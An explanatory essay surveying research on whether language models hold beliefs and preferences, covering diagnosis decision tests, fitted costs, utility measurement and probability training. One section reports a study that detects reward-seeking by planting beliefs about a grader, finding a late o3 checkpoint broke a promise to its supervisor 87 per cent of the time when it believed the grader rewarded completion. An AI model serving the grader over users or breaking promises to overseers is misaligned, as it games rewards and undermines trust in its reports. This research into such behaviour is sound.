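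This test doesn't require any assumption about how bad the model considers each kind of error. If the model's utilities depend only on what it does and whether the patient is ill, the evidence can affect its choice only by changing its credence. Among patients for whom its credence is the same, any remaining differences in its choices are noise, unrelated to who is ill. But the utilities must not depend directly on the evidence. Otherwise we could explain any decision by saying that the model likes to make that diagnosis when it sees that chart, which is the same trick that lets us call a twitching creature a utility maximiser.

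A credence should also affect what the model does. As the model's stated probability of illness rises, its choices should move towards actions that suit an ill patient better than a healthy one. We can score these choices as 0 for ruling the condition out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it.

| Stated probability | Rules it out | Defers | Diagnoses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.1 |
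| about 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.5 |
| about 90% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.85 |

The average score rises at each step, as it should. A program searches for any set of scores that makes the average rise, so the researchers don't have to know the scores in advance. If the model chose in the same proportions at 10 and 90 per cent but differently at 50 per cent, no scores would make the average rise at both steps.

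In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked, though usually not much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 15 per cent for Llama-4 Scout, and by 5 to 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and both versions of GPT-5. In nine combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction as the probability rose. The evidence for this pattern was weaker in six others, and Llama-4 Scout's choices about fever violated it.

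Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when some nearly rational agent, with the stated probabilities as its credences, would behave the same way. Passing therefore doesn't prove that the model has those credences, and a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might pass too.

The stated probabilities also broke the rules of probability. If half of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 40 per cent chance of illness and non-smokers 20 per cent, it should give a 30 per cent chance to a patient whose smoking status it doesn't know. The models typically missed such averages by much more than a simple statistical program did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. Stated probabilities can still guide decisions without being perfectly coherent credences, as is surely true of people's.

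### One number behind sixteen answers

A single stated probability may be a poor measure of a belief, so Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases, in three domains. The model had to judge whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

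Three of the questions were different ways of asking how likely something was, and 13 were requests for a decision. Most of the decisions came in equivalent versions. For example, the model might have to act if the probability is above 20 per cent, treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to take a bet that wins 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. If p is the probability of the event, an agent that maximises expected points should accept this bet when 4p − (1 − p) is above 0, which again means when p is above 20 per cent.

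Smolin and Wilder assumed that all 16 answers depend on one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They required a higher number always to make the relevant action more likely, because without this restriction one number could encode any behaviour. After fitting these relationships on some of the cases, they inferred the hidden number in new cases from a model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also used its decisions to predict its answers about likelihood.

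For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and predictability broadly rose with general capability. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable improvement. For the best models, the single question asking for a numerical probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so it is a fairly good measure on its own.

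Smolin and Wilder also fitted the relationships on two domains and two ways of presenting the decision, then used them to predict answers in the third domain with the third presentation. For the most capable models, these predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. This is hard to explain if each answer is a separate reaction to the wording of a prompt.

The equivalent decisions are the most direct evidence on whether values and credences separate. Changing the loss from a missed case should change the probability at which the model acts, but not how probable it thinks the event is. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder examined closely, came close to this pattern. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision presented in terms of losses. That could be risk aversion or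 a failure to apply the instructions properly. Since the researchers supplied the losses, the results don't show what a model prefers when nobody tells it what matters.

It is also unclear whether the hidden number is a belief of the model or of a single run. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case and then state a probability, about half the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Training gives a model's runs similar beliefs, but two runs can reason about the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

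### What do a model's decisions imply about its preferences?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, returned to the four medical tasks to find out how the models weigh different errors when they aren't told how to. Suppose a model assigns a loss of 1 to diagnosing a healthy patient, 2 to missing an illness and 0.2 to deferring, and its credence in illness is 0.3. Diagnosing illness has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, ruling it out 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and deferring 0.2, so the model should defer.

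The researchers ran this calculation backwards. They treated a model's stated probabilities as its credences, assumed that it chooses options with lower expected costs more often, and looked for the costs that made its actual decisions most probable. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, because their overall scale depends on how much randomness one assumes in the model's choices.

The method relies on the probabilities the model states, but random errors in them have little effect. Noise that shifted them by about 10 per cent changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5 per cent. A systematic error would matter more. If a model always stated half its real credence, the fitted cost of missing an illness would be about twice what it should be.

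Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to report their own costs. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched what an agent with the given costs would do.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
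| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have a built-in advantage, because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. In some tasks a match is also easy, because the models almost always deferred, which any low enough cost of deferring would explain. Even so, the gaps are large, and the models typically exaggerated how much worse they treat a missed illness than a false alarm. Asking a model about its preferences is therefore much less reliable than asking it for a probability.

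For the last column, the prompt included the probability that the model had stated in a separate conversation. GPT-5's decisions at high reasoning then matched its newly fitted costs every time. The models can evidently combine a probability with a set of costs, but they don't always do so when the prompt leaves out the probability.

### Changing one part and holding the other fixed

If a model's credences and preferences are separate, we should be able to change one and predict the result by assuming the other stays the same. Yamin and colleagues tested this by telling the model which costs to use in some prompts and giving it an accurate probability for the patient in others. They simulated how much each change would reduce the losses of an agent that minimises expected cost, and correlated this with how much the model reduced its losses. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose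 and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| What the prompt supplied | What changed in the simulation | Correlation with the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Costs, to those in the prompt | 0.56 |
| Costs | Costs, to those fitted to the model's new decisions | 0.91 |
| Accurate probabilities | Credences only | −0.26 |
| Accurate probabilities | Credences, and costs fitted to the new decisions | 0.75 |

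When the prompt supplied costs, the models often adopted them only partly, overshot them or even moved in the opposite direction, so the correlation is only 0.56 if we assume that they adopted the costs exactly. It rises to 0.91 if we use the costs that the models seem to have adopted and keep their credences fixed. This is weaker evidence than a forecast would be, because the costs were fitted to the same decisions they are used to predict. The fitted costs might also reflect a change in credence. But the results were very similar when Yamin and colleagues used probabilities that the models stated after being told the costs, which suggests that the credences changed little.

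When the prompt supplied probabilities, however, the gains predicted with costs held fixed had a slightly negative relationship with the actual gains, because the models also started to act as if deferring had a higher cost. In the example above, the model defers at a credence of 0.3. If the prompt tells it that the probability of illness is 0.15, ruling illness out has an expected cost of 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, which is still more than the 0.2 for deferring, so a model with unchanged costs would defer again. A model that rules illness out is acting as if deferring cost more than 0.3.

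Giving the models their own stated probabilities also changed the fitted costs substantially, so better information can't be the whole explanation. Including a number in the prompt seems to make the models more decisive.

In these tasks, a prompt can change how a model trades off deferring against making mistakes and leave its credences largely unchanged, but a prompt that supplies a new credence also changes the trade-off. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct an agent's beliefs while keeping its values, as Yudkowsky proposed for the man about to drink bleach.

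### Does a better belief lead to a better decision?

Training can also change the two parts. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems with known probabilities and stated costs. This let the researchers divide each loss into the amount that comes from stating a wrong probability and the amount that comes from not doing what the stated probability implies.

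Suppose the true probability of hail is 0.3, a false alarm has a loss of 2, and missed hail has a loss of 8. Issuing a warning has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and staying silent has an expected loss of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If a model stays silent, its expected loss is therefore 1 higher than if it had warned.

| Probability the model states | Decision | Total loss | Loss from the stated belief | Loss from not following it |
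|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | silent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | silent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | warns | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, the model decides better than its stated belief would allow, which suggests that it relied on a different belief when deciding.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tables of invented data, hail forecasts and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate probabilities made the model's probabilities more accurate, but improved its decisions much less when it made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but hardly improved the stated probabilities. The model may have learned to go directly from evidence to action, rather like the Q-learner whose stored numbers already combine probability and value. Rewarding accurate probabilities and good decisions on separate examples improved both.

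This kind of separation is unhelpful. On Jackson's account, a more accurate credence should usually lead to better choices, but in Qwen3-8B the stated belief could improve without much effect on what the model did.

Larger models seem to connect their credences and preferences better. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts that paid $1 for solving a programming task and cost them $1 for failing. They chose tasks so that each model had an even chance of solving the next one. All the models were overconfident. A model that puts its chance of success at 0.7 expects to gain $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40 from a contract whose true expected value is zero, so accepting is reasonable given its beliefs. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were broadly consistent with maximising expected utility given their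 own estimates, and that inaccurate estimates caused the poor decisions.

After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of those it was offered, although the chance of success it stated had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong risk aversion, which would mean the model's preferences had changed. But it might instead have become less confident than it said, and we can't tell which happened from its choices and statements alone.

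### Changing beliefs to reveal goals

Two models with different goals may behave identically if they believe the same act serves both goals. This is a practical problem for developers who train a model with a grader, a program that scores the model's answers. A model that wants to do what users ask and one that only wants a high score will give the same answers as long as the grader rewards doing what users ask. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells such models apart by changing what the models believe about the grader.

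Researchers train two copies of a model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that describe what different people and programs prefer. The documents for the first copy imply that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. The documents for the second copy swap these preferences. If the code follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies, the model is serving the grader. The documents don't describe how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate a description of AI behavior.

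Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader didn't work. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model could similarly reason that users probably like whatever the grader rewards. Giving users and the grader opposite preferences removes this ambiguity. Højmark and colleagues also avoid putting the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

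To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that the user-pleasing model favoured users over the grader. The researchers think the training was at fault, since the original model already tended to favour the grader.

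They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model also became more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences during training, while its sensitivity to differences between users, the leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

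All this assumes that the documents change only the model's beliefs, which the medical experiments show isn't always true. It may not be true here either. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version of o3 well below its original level, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made the model more honest. But a side effect that is the same in both copies cancels out when we compare them, and it would not easily explain why the difference between the copies grew so much during training. The evidence that the late version of o3 served the grader is therefore fairly strong, though it comes from a single training run. It doesn't show whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

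### Do models have stable preferences of their own?

The medical studies fitted preferences over three options in one kind of task. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find a language model's preferences over a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the choices.

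Larger models had more coherent preferences. The chance that a model would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A fell below 1 per cent in the largest. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results, even when the prompt didn't include the odds. Suppose only two of a party's candidates could win an election. The model assigns their victories utilities of 6 and 2, and thinks the first is three times as likely to win. It should then value a victory for the party at 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. The model has to supply the probabilities itself and combine them with its utilities, so getting this right is better evidence of credences and preferences working together than a consistent ranking is.

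Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. In GPT-4o's, one Japanese life seemed to be worth about ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

However, consistent choices in one format may not reflect stable preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across formats, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten American lives per Japanese life into about 25 or about 4.

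The models' preferences may depend on the task. Or a model writing a Reddit post may choose what it believes such a post would say, so that its choice partly reflects its belief about the genre. Either way, a utility function measured with bare questions is a poor guide to what the model will do in use. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out more basic conditions that a model's answers must meet to count as stable preferences. For instance, a model should choose two labels for the same option equally often.

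Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes with higher fitted utilities. They repeated the measurements on seven models and found the same coherence. The fitted utilities predicted about 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. If the models cared about the outcomes, they should have worked harder for the ones they ranked highly. But judges who didn't know which promise a model had received preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

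The models could do better work when a prompt urged them to make an effort, and judges preferred the result about 77 per cent of the time. Another possible explanation is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, so they lacked a credence rather than a preference. Yet when the promised result was harmful, the work got worse, and judges preferred it to work with no promise attached only about 40 per cent of the time. The models therefore responded somewhat to the consequences, though they may have been reacting to harmful words that training had taught them to avoid.

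These results don't refute *Utility Engineering*, which reports that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time when answering freely. But there, too, the models only said what they would choose. Zhou and Ackerman show that such a ranking can be coherent without giving the model any reason to try harder.

### Are these only descriptions of behaviour?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that language models believe or want anything. The researchers looked mainly at inputs and outputs, and a model might produce the right pattern of answers without having beliefs, just as an agent can choose as if it maximised expected utility without calculating anything. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) discusses the related worry that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users, and may only be a "stochastic parrot" that repeats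 patterns in its training text.

Interpretationists reply that the sceptic is asking for something that belief doesn't require. In the version Smolin and Wilder take from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Can AI systems have free will?* argues more cautiously that if treating a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what it does, that is at least good evidence that it is one. This argument is based on Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance.

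Inconsistency alone doesn't refute this reply. People also give different answers when a question is worded differently, and the probabilities they give are often inconsistent, but we still say they have beliefs. The interpretation of models' answers is also more testable than the claim that a twitching creature maximises utility. Smolin and Wilder allowed only one number for each case and a simple relationship between that number and each answer, so their predictions could easily have failed, and for weaker models they often did.

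Other philosophers think that a belief must also be something inside the system that represents the world and helps to cause what the system does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Højmark and colleagues describe stronger evidence from an Anthropic experiment. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation was influencing what it did.

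The interpretationist reply is persuasive about beliefs, but it applies the same standard to preferences. If a system has a preference when attributing one helps predict what the system does, then a ranking that changes with the genre and doesn't affect effort is weak evidence of a preference. An interpretationist should be fairly confident that the most capable models have credences about particular questions, such as whether a player is the werewolf, but much less confident that they have a single set of preferences across tasks.
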